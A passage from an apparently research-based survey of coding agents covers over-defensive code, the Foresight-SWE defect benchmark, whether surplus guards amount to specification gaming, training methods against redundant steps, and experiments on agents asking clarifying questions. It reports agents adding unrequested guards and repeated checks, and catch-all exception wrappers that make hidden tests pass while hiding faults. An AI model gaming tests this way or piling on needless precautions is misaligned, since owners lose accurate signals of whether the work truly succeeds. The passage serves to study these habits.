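The proportion of unneeded code was higher on DeepSWE, a set of larger tasks that mostly add features. About 20% of agents' code blocks were unneeded, similar to the developers' share. Models that completed more DeepSWE tasks also left more unneeded code (rank correlation 0.59), but Goel and colleagues found no such link on SWE-bench Verified. Larger tasks leave more cases for the programmer to decide, which may give a capable model more room to add behaviour nobody requested.

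## Tests built from later bug fixes: whether agents guard the cases that matter

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' extra caution catches real defects. It used 212 tasks in which a human developer's accepted change had introduced a defect that a later change repaired. Eleven models completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but they completed the task and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. An agent can therefore add many guards and still miss the one the program needs. The people running these projects had missed the same defects, so the result doesn't show that the agent should have asked them a question instead.

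### Pairs of changes from real projects

The benchmark, Foresight-SWE, consists of pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. In each pair, the original change completes its task but introduces a defect, which the later change repairs. The agent receives the project as it stood before the original change, with a description of that task. The researchers then run two sets of hidden tests on the agent's work, one for the task and one taken from the later repair.

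In some pairs, a developer had written that the defect was "broken by" a particular pull request. For more than 90% of the pairs they collected, the researchers relied on an algorithm called SZZ, which looks up the earlier change that last touched the lines a repair deleted or rewrote. That change may only have reformatted the lines, so SZZ often identifies the wrong one. In 376 cases where a maintainer had named the change that caused the bug, SZZ gave an answer for 262 and was wrong in 90 of them. Two language models then reviewed its answers and rejected 77 of the 90 wrong ones and 18 of the 172 right ones. About 8% of the remaining answers were wrong.

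The repair's tests also had to fail after the original change and pass after the repair, which confirms that the defect existed in between. Of 11,609 candidate pairs, 492 passed every check, and the researchers chose their 212 from these. A co-author who hadn't helped build the benchmark examined a tenth of the pairs and agreed with 90.9% of them.

SZZ can't trace a repair that only adds lines, because there is no old line to look up. Adding a missing guard is often that kind of repair, so missing guards are probably rarer in Foresight-SWE than in real projects.

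### Results for eleven models

The main measure is the foresight resolve rate:

```
foresight resolve rate =
    tasks where the agent passes all tests for the task
    and all tests for the later defect / all tasks
```

The anticipation score is the average share of the later tests that an agent passes, whether or not it completes the task.

| Model | Completed the task | Anticipation score | Foresight resolve rate |
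|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5% | 31.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 28.8% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 28.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.5% | 23.9% | 15.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.7% | 19.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.5% | 28.4% | 7.5% |
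| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 21.7% | 26.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 6.1% |

The lowest-ranked models score poorly mainly because they seldom complete the original task. Anticipation scores vary much less, and models that are better at the task do not appear to be better at anticipating defects. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, completed four in five tasks but had the lowest anticipation score.

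A language model estimated that 125 of the 212 repairs would take a developer less than 15 minutes, but the average foresight resolve rate for those was only 18.3%. For repairs estimated to take more than an hour, it was 2.1%.

Agents also did worse on silent defects, where the program returns a wrong answer without raising an error that an exception handler could catch. They completed the task and avoided the defect in 12.5% of these cases, compared with 18.5% where the defect raised an error. Silent defects made up 129 of the 212 defects.

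These results don't show that agents do worse than people. The researchers chose only pairs in which the human developer's original change fails the later tests, so the human score is zero by construction. For the same reason, the results don't show how often agents' changes contain defects in general. Yu, Cao and colleagues come closer to measuring that rate in *SWE-ABS*. They wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were not selected for human mistakes, and those tests rejected 19.78% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted.

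Security benchmarks built in a similar way show the same gap, though with models from 2025. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on writing 186 features that human developers had once implemented insecurely. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. In *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the best agent produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks.

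### A generator that can be read only once

All eleven models missed one defect that took a single line to repair. The task involved a library that builds a class from a list of fields. Programmers can supply a function that alters the list first. The library had always checked the order of the fields before running that function, and the models had to make it check the order afterwards.

The function may return a generator, which produces items one at a time and can be read only once. In simplified form, the flawed change looks like this:

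```python
fields = change_fields(fields)            # may be a generator
check_order(fields)                       # reads every item
names = [field.name for field in fields]  # nothing left to read
```

Under the old order, the library read the function's output only once, so generators worked. Now the check uses up the items and the class ends up with no fields. The repair stores the items so that later lines can read them as often as they like:

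```python
fields = tuple(change_fields(fields))
```

The guards that agents typically write would not have helped. An exception handler around the first line would catch nothing, because the function returns normally. An `if not fields` check for an empty result would also miss the problem, because Python treats a generator as true even when it has nothing left. To avoid the defect, an agent has to notice that the new code reads the output twice and consider what kinds of output can't be read twice. It could do that from the code alone, and the call to `tuple` does no harm if nobody uses generators.

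Patel and colleagues don't name the library, but their description matches attrs, a widely used Python package. According to attrs' *Changelog*, version 25.2.0 moved the order check on 12 March 2025, and version 25.3.0 restored support for generators the next day.

### Noticing the defect is harder than repairing it

To test whether the agents could repair these defects, the researchers gave five of the models a description of each defect and the project from just before the repair. The models fixed 91.2% of the defects on average. When nobody mentioned the defect, the same five had a foresight resolve rate of 19.9%.

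The comparison is somewhat uneven because the original changes were larger, with a median of 99 edited lines against 15 for the repairs, and an agent had to complete the original task as well as avoid the defect. But these five models completed about 75% of the original tasks, so failing the task explains only part of the gap. Even when they completed the task, they avoided the defect only about 27% of the time.

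Agents also find few defects when told to look for them. The researchers cite best success rates of 9.5% on SWE-sweep and 20.0% on Active-SWE, a similar test of finding and repairing unreported bugs.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that agents often recognised a security risk in their own code but left a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing it.

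### What a prompt to consider edge cases gains and costs

The researchers tried two remedies on three models. The first was a prompt telling the agent to predict edge cases by checking how other code uses the part it is changing and which inputs the task doesn't mention. It also told the agent to stay within the requested behaviour and not to harden unrelated code. The prompt ruled out asking for clarification with the instruction "Work those out yourself, from the codebase". The second remedy was a self-review, in which the agent inspected its finished work with the review command built into Claude Code or Codex and fixed any problems it found.

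| Model | Measure | No remedy | Edge-case prompt | Self-review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed the task | 84.4% | 82.5% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| | Foresight resolve rate | 18.4% | 31.6% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Completed the task | 77.8% | 75.5% | 68.4% | 64.6% |
| | Foresight resolve rate | 24.5% | 32.5% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Completed the task | 59.9% | 44.8% | 57.1% | 42.5% |
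| | Foresight resolve rate | 17.0% | 13.7% | 18.4% | 14.2% |

With the edge-case prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol both did the job and avoided the defect in 28 more tasks, and it completed only four fewer tasks overall. With the same prompt, Sonnet 5 completed 32 fewer tasks, and its foresight resolve rate fell. Self-review gave Opus 5 its best result, with 24 more tasks free of the defect, but it completed 20 fewer tasks overall.

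Differences of a few tasks may be due to chance. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* ran each combination three times, and in 22% of combinations the identical runs differed in whether a vulnerability was present.

The extra caution can cause new failures, as it did in one example from aiohttp, a Python networking library. A developer had fixed a bug that made cancelled requests release a connection too early, but the fix did not clearly separate releasing a connection from closing it. Without the prompt, Opus 5 took the same approach and reproduced the defect. With the prompt, it separated the two operations, as the later repair did, but it also made other cleanup changes that broke the original task. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their security tasks, where hints about likely weaknesses made the code more secure but lowered the share of working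 solutions by about seven percentage points.

A developer might accept some of this loss, because a change that breaks the requested feature is often obvious as soon as someone tries it, while a hidden defect can stay in released software for months.

### Whether a question would have exposed these defects

A median of 88 days passed between the original change and its repair. In Django, one of the projects the researchers searched, fixed bugs took a median of 5.3 days from report to repair, so for much of the 88 days probably nobody had reported the defect. If the maintainers didn't know about a problem, an agent that asked them a general question would probably have learned nothing.

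In one case the maintainers did get a question. The testing tool pytest tries to skip folders that hold a virtual environment, a private copy of Python with its own packages. It recognised them by looking for any of several activation scripts, but this check failed with one Windows version of Python. In lazka (2024), *Support venv detection on Windows with mingw Python*, a user offered three solutions. Pytest could look for the scripts in more places, check first for a marker file called `pyvenv.cfg`, or rely on that file alone. The user added that they might be missing something.

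One maintainer knew of no reason not to switch to the simpler test, and another agreed that the marker file was sufficient "as far as I know". The user checked the official standard for virtual environments, which confirmed this. Twenty-three days after pytest adopted the change, a regression appeared for users of conda, another tool for managing packages and environments. Conda's environments don't contain the marker file, so pytest had begun collecting test files from installed packages.

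The maintainers hadn't withheld a requirement. According to the note on the repair, *[PR #12656/6c806b49 backport][8.3.x] explicitly detect conda envs* (2024), the old code had recognised conda environments by accident, because it tested "too many files". A more specific question, such as whether conda environments have the marker file, might have exposed the problem, but only someone who already suspected the answer would have asked it.

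The discarded check also suggests that some guards that look redundant are useful. If pytest had looked for the marker file first and kept the old check as a fallback, it would probably still have recognised conda environments. But anyone who trusted the standard would have thought the fallback unnecessary, and a benchmark of unnecessary precautions could easily have counted it as a violation.

What an agent should do about a gap in the requirements therefore depends on where the missing information is:

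| What is missing | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or decision the client has but hasn't stated | What a blank price means | A question to the client |
| A consequence of the change that the code already shows | The generator that the library now reads twice | Tracing how other code uses the changed part, and trying unusual inputs |
| A fact known only to people outside the project | Conda environments lack the marker file | Trying the change in other users' setups, or asking those people |
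| Something nobody has noticed | The debris that blinded a spacecraft | Testing under odd conditions, and guards that report the unexpected |

Foresight-SWE provides little evidence about the first row. Its selection rules exclude repairs that merely reversed a deliberate decision because of community pressure or policy. They also flag tests whose expected results an agent couldn't work out from the task. The blank price would probably not qualify, because the right behaviour depends on the owner. So the low scores are evidence that agents overlook problems, not that they fail to ask. Simulated-client experiments test the first row directly, and in them the client's answers often help.

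### A score that ignores surplus guards

An unnecessary guard doesn't lower an agent's foresight resolve rate unless it breaks a test. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that an agent could anticipate many defects and still produce poor or overly general code. Training a model on this measure alone would reward it for adding as many guards as it could, since any of them might match the later repair.

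Tests of restraint have the opposite weakness. Gloaguen and colleagues test whether agents leave working code alone, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on their 200 tasks.

Caution and foresight may also be hard to separate in current models. Opus 5 had the highest rate of unnecessary precautions in ParanoiaEval and the highest foresight resolve rate here. The five models that appear in both benchmarks rank in nearly the same order on each, except that Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol swap places. Five models are too few to establish a link, and most of the precautions in ParanoiaEval concern process rather than code. Still, it would be worth checking whether a model trained to take fewer unnecessary precautions also misses more real defects.

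## Training experiments and theory: is over-defence specification gaming?

Repeated tests and other unnecessary steps in an agent's process are poor examples of specification gaming, because they usually earn the agent no extra reward. Training just fails to discourage them. A guard in code, however, can determine whether a test passes. Some guards clearly game the tests, but nobody seems to have measured what share of agents' guards do this.

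### Four explanations and their predictions

A crash fails a test, but a silent fallback, such as the database function that returns zero, can turn that failure into a pass. According to the gaming explanation, reinforcement learning could therefore teach the model, over many attempts, to catch every exception.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) also suspected that training causes over-defence, writing on X that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He said in the same post that he didn't know what AI companies do during training, so this is an expert's impression of the finished models. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's later comment that coding suits reinforcement learning partly because tests give a yes-or-no reward.

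A second possibility is that surplus work is a habit that training neither reinforces nor removes, because it doesn't affect the reward. The model may have picked up the habit from any source.

Over-defence could also be a learned preference. Models learn from public code and textbooks, which contain plenty of error handling, and from people or other models that grade their answers. Graders can spot a missing check more easily than a needless one, because recognising a needless check takes knowledge of the whole program. Graders who read quickly may therefore favour code that looks thorough.

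Finally, the agent may be hedging reasonably. Hidden tests can include inputs that the task description doesn't cover, and during training there is usually nobody to ask. A guard adds only a few lines, while one failed test can lose the whole reward. Even if only one task in twenty includes a test for a missing value, guarding against it is worthwhile.

| Explanation | What happens if someone removes the guard or extra step | What should reduce the habit |
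|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Some passing solutions fail, because the guard was hiding a fault | Tests that check the result, not just that the program finishes |
| Reward-neutral habit | Test results stay the same | A reward or penalty for the surplus itself |
| Learned taste | Test results stay the same | Different training examples or graders |
| Reasonable hedging | Some solutions fail on inputs the task didn't mention | Telling the agent what matters, or letting it ask |

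All four explanations could be true of different guards. Some guards would affect test results under either gaming or hedging, so a test that fails after a guard is removed can't distinguish the two. Someone also has to judge whether the guard hid a fault or handled the case as the owner would want. ParanoiaEval found that a relevant fact halved unnecessary precautions, which fits hedging, though the other half remained.

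### Silent forks

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why training doesn't remove unnecessary steps. It defines a silent fork as a turn at which some of the agent's possible next actions are excessive and others aren't, but all are equally likely to lead to success.

In one case, the user asked the agent to run a test file and report whether it passed. All five tests passed in 0.74 seconds. The agent then reasoned that it "could run the pytest command again to verify the results", and did so before reporting. It would have succeeded just as well without the second run.

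To see why an outcome reward can't discourage the second run, suppose the agent stops with probability *p* and otherwise runs the test again, and it has a 97% chance of success either way:

```
expected reward = p × 0.97 + (1 − p) × 0.97 = 0.97
```

The result doesn't depend on *p*, so changing how often the agent stops can't raise the reward. The decision whether to stop therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. More refined methods credit each step with how much it raises the chance of success, but here that credit is 0.97 − 0.97 = 0 for every step.

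This explains why the habit persists but not how it began. The proof also covers only the decision at the fork, but a model uses the same parameters in every situation. If running a test twice helped the model find bugs on other tasks, training could have encouraged reruns on those tasks, and the habit could have spread to tasks where reruns are useless.

To see how often such forks occur, the researchers generated 368 tasks from 34 Python and Go projects. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on them and used a rule-based checker to find the first excessive action in each run. During training, over-defensive runs succeeded 97.8% of the time and the others 96.5%. The small difference doesn't show that the extra work helped, because the two groups contain different mixes of tasks.

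The researchers also examined 317 forks at which a successful run first became excessive. At 316 of them, neither the excessive action nor the alternative changed the repository. In the one exception, the agent edited a test file before running the tests again.

When the request set no limit on checking, the model's over-defensive runs typically took 1.5 times as long as its other successful runs on the same task.

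Four larger models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3) showed the same pattern on 48 test tasks. Their over-defensive runs succeeded 98.8% to 100% of the time, compared with 99.5% to 100% for all runs in which the request stated how much to check. The models did excessive work in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs when the request didn't state this, and in 2.6% to 21.4% when it did.

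The last two figures depend on a debatable rule. Some requests that set no limit asked the agent only to see whether the tests pass now, and the checker counted running the project's full test suite as excessive. Such a request is underspecified, and many developers would reasonably take "the tests" to mean the full suite.

### Why penalising whole runs failed

An obvious remedy is to reward a run only if it succeeds without any excessive action. Luo and colleagues tried this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

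A run earns this reward only if the agent acts with restraint at every silent fork. If a run has six forks and the agent chooses well half the time at each, the chance of a clean run is 0.5⁶, or one in 64. The researchers' formula gives the share of groups whose rewards differ:

```
share of groups with a signal = 1 − (1 − ρ)^G − ρ^G
```

Here ρ is the chance of a clean run and *G* is the number of attempts in a group. The two subtracted terms are the chances that no attempt is clean and that all of them are. With eight attempts, the formula gives:

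| Silent forks in a run | Chance of a clean run | Groups with any signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 66% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but the experiment ran into the same problem. On tasks without a stated limit, every attempt received the same reward in 71% of groups, and no attempt was clean in 56%. No attempt was clean in 26% of groups whose typical attempt had four commands or fewer, compared with 74% of groups whose typical attempt had five to eight.

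After 12 rounds of training, the rate of excessive work had gone from 59.4% to 64.6%, a change that could be due to chance.

### Training on one decision at a time

The researchers' alternative, ForkDPO, trains the model on single decisions. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely.

To build a pair, the researchers find the first excessive action in a successful run, return the model to that point, and sample up to 12 alternatives. They keep the first alternative that does only what the task still requires: submitting if all the required checks have run, or running a missing check if not. The pair is this alternative and the agent's original action.

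Sampling produced an acceptable alternative at 264 of the 317 forks, so the model could usually show restraint. For the other 53, the researchers used a submission from another clean run of the same task. They also added 190 pairs in which the agent still had a check to run, and running it was preferred to submitting early.

They tested the trained model on 48 tasks from four projects that it hadn't seen in training. As a comparison, they trained another copy with DPO on pairs from random points in the runs. These are the results for requests without a stated limit:

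| Measure | Original model | DPO at random points | ForkDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with excessive work | 70.3% | 67.7% | 58.9% |
| Ran the full test suite | 53.6% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Only other excess, such as repeated tests | 16.7% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Runs that succeeded | 94.3% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Median time per run | 143 s | 128 s | 90 s |

ForkDPO lowered the overall rate by 11.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 19.8). Nearly all of the reduction was in repeated tests and other small extras. The result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on whether running the full suite was excessive.

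The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests. The model's rate before training was 59.4% in the GRPO evaluation and 70.3% in the ForkDPO evaluation, a difference nearly as large as ForkDPO's whole improvement. Some of that difference may be chance, because the GRPO evaluation used half as many runs per task. The comparison with random points is more reliable because both versions had the same number of runs.

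The pairs about missing checks were essential, because a model trained only to do less will also skip necessary work. In an earlier round without them, the model submitted without a required check in up to 11.9% of runs on one set of test tasks. On the tasks that had supplied the training pairs, the share of runs in which it did everything asked fell from 99% to 70%.

### What the silent-fork result leaves open

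Many of these forks were silent because of how the researchers designed the tasks. In 279 of the 368 tasks, the agent only had to run some tests and report the result, and the run succeeded as long as the repository was unchanged. Rerunning the tests could hardly affect whether the run succeeded. Most of the other tasks asked the agent to add one entry to a list.

Repairing a bug is different, because another test may reveal a mistake that the agent then fixes. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in agents' solutions, and tests that the agents had added or strengthened caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. The silent-fork experiment shows how training affects extra checks that make no difference to success, but it doesn't show how common such checks are in harder work.

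Luo and colleagues also didn't train a model on the outcome reward alone and compare its habits before and after. Their proof and success rates imply that such training would leave these choices unchanged, but this is worth testing, especially because habits can spread between tasks.

Most importantly for the question of gaming, the experiment concerns the agent's process. A guard differs from a repeated test because it changes the repository, which determines whether the hidden tests pass. A few tasks did check for surplus guards, for example by asking the agent to delete an unused file or add an optional parameter, but neither the original model nor the ForkDPO version wrote one in these runs, so there was no habit to reduce.

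### Guards that change a test result

Suppose a hidden test gives the shop's importer a blank price and expects an error called `InvalidPrice`. An agent could write this:

```python
def import_orders(path):
    try:
        return parse_orders(read_file(path))
    except Exception:
        raise InvalidPrice("An order has no valid price")
```

The test passes, because the blank price causes an error and the handler turns it into `InvalidPrice`. But the program reports the same error if the file is missing or the disk fails, so the owner may spend an hour looking for a bad price that doesn't exist. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists this kind of wrapper as a form of test gaming. It rates the wrapper as fairly serious, though less serious than tampering with the testing system.

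Such tricks may account for only a small part of the gap between passing tests and working software. *SpecBench* (2026) had agents build large programs and compared their scores on validation tests with their scores on held-out tests that combine several features. One program passed 97% of the validation tests and none of the held-out ones.

When the researchers inspected the programs, however, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, features worked alone but failed together, or the program mishandled edge cases. In a database task, for example, agents often wrote a separate handler for each part of a query, and the handlers failed when a query combined those parts. A mishandled edge case may need another guard, so these agents sometimes took too little care with the kind of case that over-defensive agents guard against.

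It is hard to tell from the code alone whether an agent wrote a guard to satisfy the tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes "evaluator-aware patching", in which an agent decides what to change by reasoning about hidden tests or the grading system. If an agent adds a check for missing values and writes that the hidden tests probably include a missing value, the agent's purpose is fairly clear. The absence of such a statement proves little, because training could have made the guard a habit. *TestJack* therefore treats an agent's written reasoning only as supporting evidence.

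### Removing code and running the tests again

To test the gaming explanation directly, researchers could take solutions that pass the hidden tests, remove only the guards and run the tests again. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. Goel and colleagues came closest by removing each block of changed code in turn, but they didn't separate guards from other code in the blocks needed to pass the tests.

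The outcome reward was neutral about the 11% of blocks that the tests didn't need. To find out what these blocks did, the researchers had a language model write extra inputs for 3,559 of them, then compared the agent's program with and without the block and with the developers' fix:

| Effect of the block on the extra inputs | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed behaviour in a way the developers' fix did not | 44.6% |
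| Made the program behave like the developers' fix | 35.5% |
| No effect | 11.5% |
| Mixed results, or the fix matched neither version | 8.5% |

Any silent fallbacks are probably in the largest group, and useful guards that no test requires are probably in the second.

Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while first writing the fix and 11% while revising it. Code from revisions was only slightly more likely to be unneeded (29%, compared with 25% for first attempts). Guards added to get past failing tests would mostly appear in revisions, so agents don't usually seem to write unneeded code for that reason. Earlier training could still have taught the model to include it from the start.

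None of this rules out gaming, because a guard that hides a fault from the tests would be among the blocks needed to pass them. An experimenter would have to find the blocks needed to pass the tests and check whether each hides a fault or handles a legitimate input. Comparing the same model before and after outcome training would then show whether training made fault-hiding guards more common.

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared solutions from five models with the developers' fixes. In 29.0% of passing solutions, the model kept code that the developers had removed and added a condition or bypass around it. Most often, the new guard handled the reported case and the old code remained the default for everything else.

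The original tests seldom checked whether the old code was gone. The researchers added such a check to 34 tasks and ran four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. The success rate was 63.2% with the original tests and 41.9% with the check added. The additional failures aren't necessarily bugs, because the check tests for particular code, and a different repair could keep that code and still work properly.

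Solutions that kept the old code behind a guard passed the tests 72.2% of the time, compared with 85.2% for solutions that deleted or replaced it. These results don't suggest that this sort of guard is a good way to earn reward. They don't show that guards lower the chance of passing either, because the difference could be due to models using guards more often on harder tasks.

### Training examples and graders

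Ebrahimi and colleagues also provide the best experimental support for learned taste. They added 12,800 examples of code deletion to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. These examples made up only 0.7% of the training text, but they reduced the model's failure rate on a benchmark of pure deletion tasks by 13.9 percentage points. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.3 points.

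The model's tendency not to delete therefore seems to come partly from having too few examples of deletion in its training data. This pilot study tested only one size of model and measured deletion rather than guards in general. A similar experiment could add examples in which a programmer removes a needless check or lets an error stop the program.

The evidence about graders is weaker. Developers in the ParanoiaEval study rated runs with surplus work lower, although the study drew their attention to it. Ebrahimi and colleagues also cite research in which maintainers reviewed 296 agent changes that had passed their tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and verbosity was one of their complaints. People who examine code closely seem to dislike surplus work, but that doesn't show what hurried graders or language models reward during training.

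Human-written code is not an obvious source of excessive guards either. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compared 920 pieces of code from four older models with human versions. On average, 43.1% of the models' code was less robust than the human code, and some of it lacked error handling for file operations. If human code alone had taught models to add too many guards, these models should have added them too. Later training may have changed how models guard their code, but the study didn't compare models at different stages of training.

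Seeing only part of a program could also lead a model to handle errors vaguely. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often raised a generic error instead of a specific one. The paper suggests that choosing a specific error can require understanding how the whole program handles failures. A model that has read only two files may use a general handler because those files don't show which errors to expect, even if training never rewarded that choice.

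### Preparing for tests the agent cannot see

Some researchers explicitly tell agents to guard against edge cases. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, gave an agent eight sets of instructions for repairing bugs. The set on defensive programming tells the agent to expect inputs well beyond the reported example "because the hidden tests probe exactly those", and lists missing values, zeros, negative numbers, wrong types and many others.

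The advice makes sense for an agent that faces hidden tests and can't ask anyone what they cover. It doesn't call for silent fallbacks, though. The agent should fix the reported problem first, then add only a few guards where data enters the program. The instructions also warn that a check which rejects valid input is a new bug.

The agent reviews its finished work under a separate prompt, which describes edge cases as "where the hidden tests live". The prompt also forbids swallowing an exception or forcing a value into the permitted range to make a symptom disappear, so an agent can prepare for unseen tests without hiding failures.

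The agent solved 184 of 500 problems with this review and 189 in single attempts without it, and at least 78% of the reviews changed no code. The review covered much more than edge cases, and the agent was a fairly small model, so the result doesn't show that hedging never helps. Patel and colleagues' edge-case prompt, described in the previous section, did help two stronger models avoid later defects.

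Hedging can also become a habit. Mohsin and colleagues built training examples from a pool that included runs under all eight sets of instructions. A model trained on such runs could learn to guard against unlikely inputs and keep doing so for a customer who has no hidden tests and would gladly answer a question.

### Applying the definition

To count as gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, over-defence must satisfy the literal specification, here the tests that determine the reward, but miss the intended outcome. The verdict differs from one kind of over-defence to another:

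| Kind of over-defence | Effect on the tests | Intended outcome | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless repeated tests or backups | Usually none | Achieved, but more slowly | No |
| A guard for a case that cannot occur | None | Achieved, with some clutter | No |
| A silent fallback for a case the tests don't cover | None | Missed if the owner wanted something else | Only on a broad reading |
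| A guard that hides a fault and turns a failure into a pass | Changes the result | Missed | Yes |

A guard that passes a hidden test by handling an unusual input correctly is not over-defence, even if the agent added it with the test in mind, because it does what the test was meant to check for.

The first verdict holds even though developers also want quick work, so a slow run doesn't achieve everything they intended. The reward leaves out speed, but the agent isn't exploiting that omission, because being slow doesn't raise its score.

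The silent fallback for an untested case is harder to classify. The importer that substitutes zero for a blank price fits the wording of the definition. But so does any bug the tests miss, including an honest mistake, and a term that broad isn't very informative.

In the robot example, flipping the block was an easier way to earn the reward than stacking it. If gaming requires that kind of advantage, the importer's fallback counts as gaming only when it helps to pass a test, such as one that includes a blank price and checks only that the import finishes. Otherwise, the fallback is a wrong guess about a requirement that the tests didn't cover.

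A stricter test can stop rewarding a fallback that hides a crash, but to avoid guessing wrong about what the owner wants, the agent needs to ask.

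## Simulated-client experiments: whether agents ask, and what asking gains

Agents write much better software when they get answers from a language model playing a client who knows all the requirements. In Li and colleagues' experiment on tasks from real freelance jobs, one model completed 6% of the tasks without a client and 49% after asking questions. But agents seldom ask on their own, and in most experiments researchers tell them to. An agent that doesn't ask may have missed the gap in its instructions, or it may have seen the gap and guessed. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether an agent notices that something is missing, asks a useful question, and uses the answer to improve the software.

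### Vague versions of real problem reports

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested all three, though on models from 2024 and 2025. They started with the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o then summarised each report, with instructions to leave out the details an agent would need. Agents worked under three conditions:

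| Condition | What the agent received | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original report | Not possible |
| Hidden | The summary | Not possible |
| Interaction | The summary | Compulsory |

GPT-4o also played the user. It had the original report and the names of the files to change. If these didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't have that information.

Getting answers raised agents' success rate by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. The figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages overstate how much of the gap between the summary and the full report the answers closed, because agents also repaired some problems from the summary alone. Sonnet 4 took more steps when it asked questions, averaging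 75 with them and 65 without.

The agents in this comparison were told in the prompt that the user was holding back details, so they didn't have to notice that themselves. The summaries were also vaguer than most incomplete reports people write, which tend to contain more code fragments, error messages and steps to reproduce the problem. The summaries mostly left out facts about a bug, such as which function fails, whereas the shop owner's blank price calls for a decision. The experiment provides little evidence about questions of that kind.

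### Whether agents ask on their own

In a second test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full report or the summary and let it choose whether to ask. They used a neutral prompt instructing the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one stating that success depended on having all the relevant details.

| Model | Neutral prompt: no question about a vague report | Neutral prompt: needless question about a full report | Strong prompt: no question about a vague report | Strong prompt: needless question about a full report |
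|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly every report, complete or not, so it was following the prompt rather than distinguishing complete reports from incomplete ones. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. Only Sonnet 4 both missed fairly few necessary questions and asked few needless ones. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked them.

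Qwen 3 Coder never asked, but its written reasoning shows that it sometimes noticed that information was missing. For a report about two-digit years in dates, it went through several conventions for assigning such years to a century, relied on memory to decide what the report probably meant, and wrote a fix that turned out to be correct.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports a similar split on tasks whose gaps become visible only as the work proceeds. Some agents were confident in a wrong belief and didn't notice the gap. Others noticed they were uncertain but made the mistake anyway, and a third group asked broad, imprecise questions. Better detection would help only the first group.

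Gulati and colleagues recorded how often newer models asked questions unprompted. They ran 300 sessions of office tasks at a simulated company, each missing a piece of information, and gave the agents a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker. That label is harsh given that every task lacked something, though some of the gaps were harmless, so a good agent wouldn't have needed to ask every time.

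Asking more questions was not associated with a higher success rate. Sonnet 4.5 completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but they describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific. The models also differ in many other ways, and both success rates are very low, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of questions.

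### What makes a question useful

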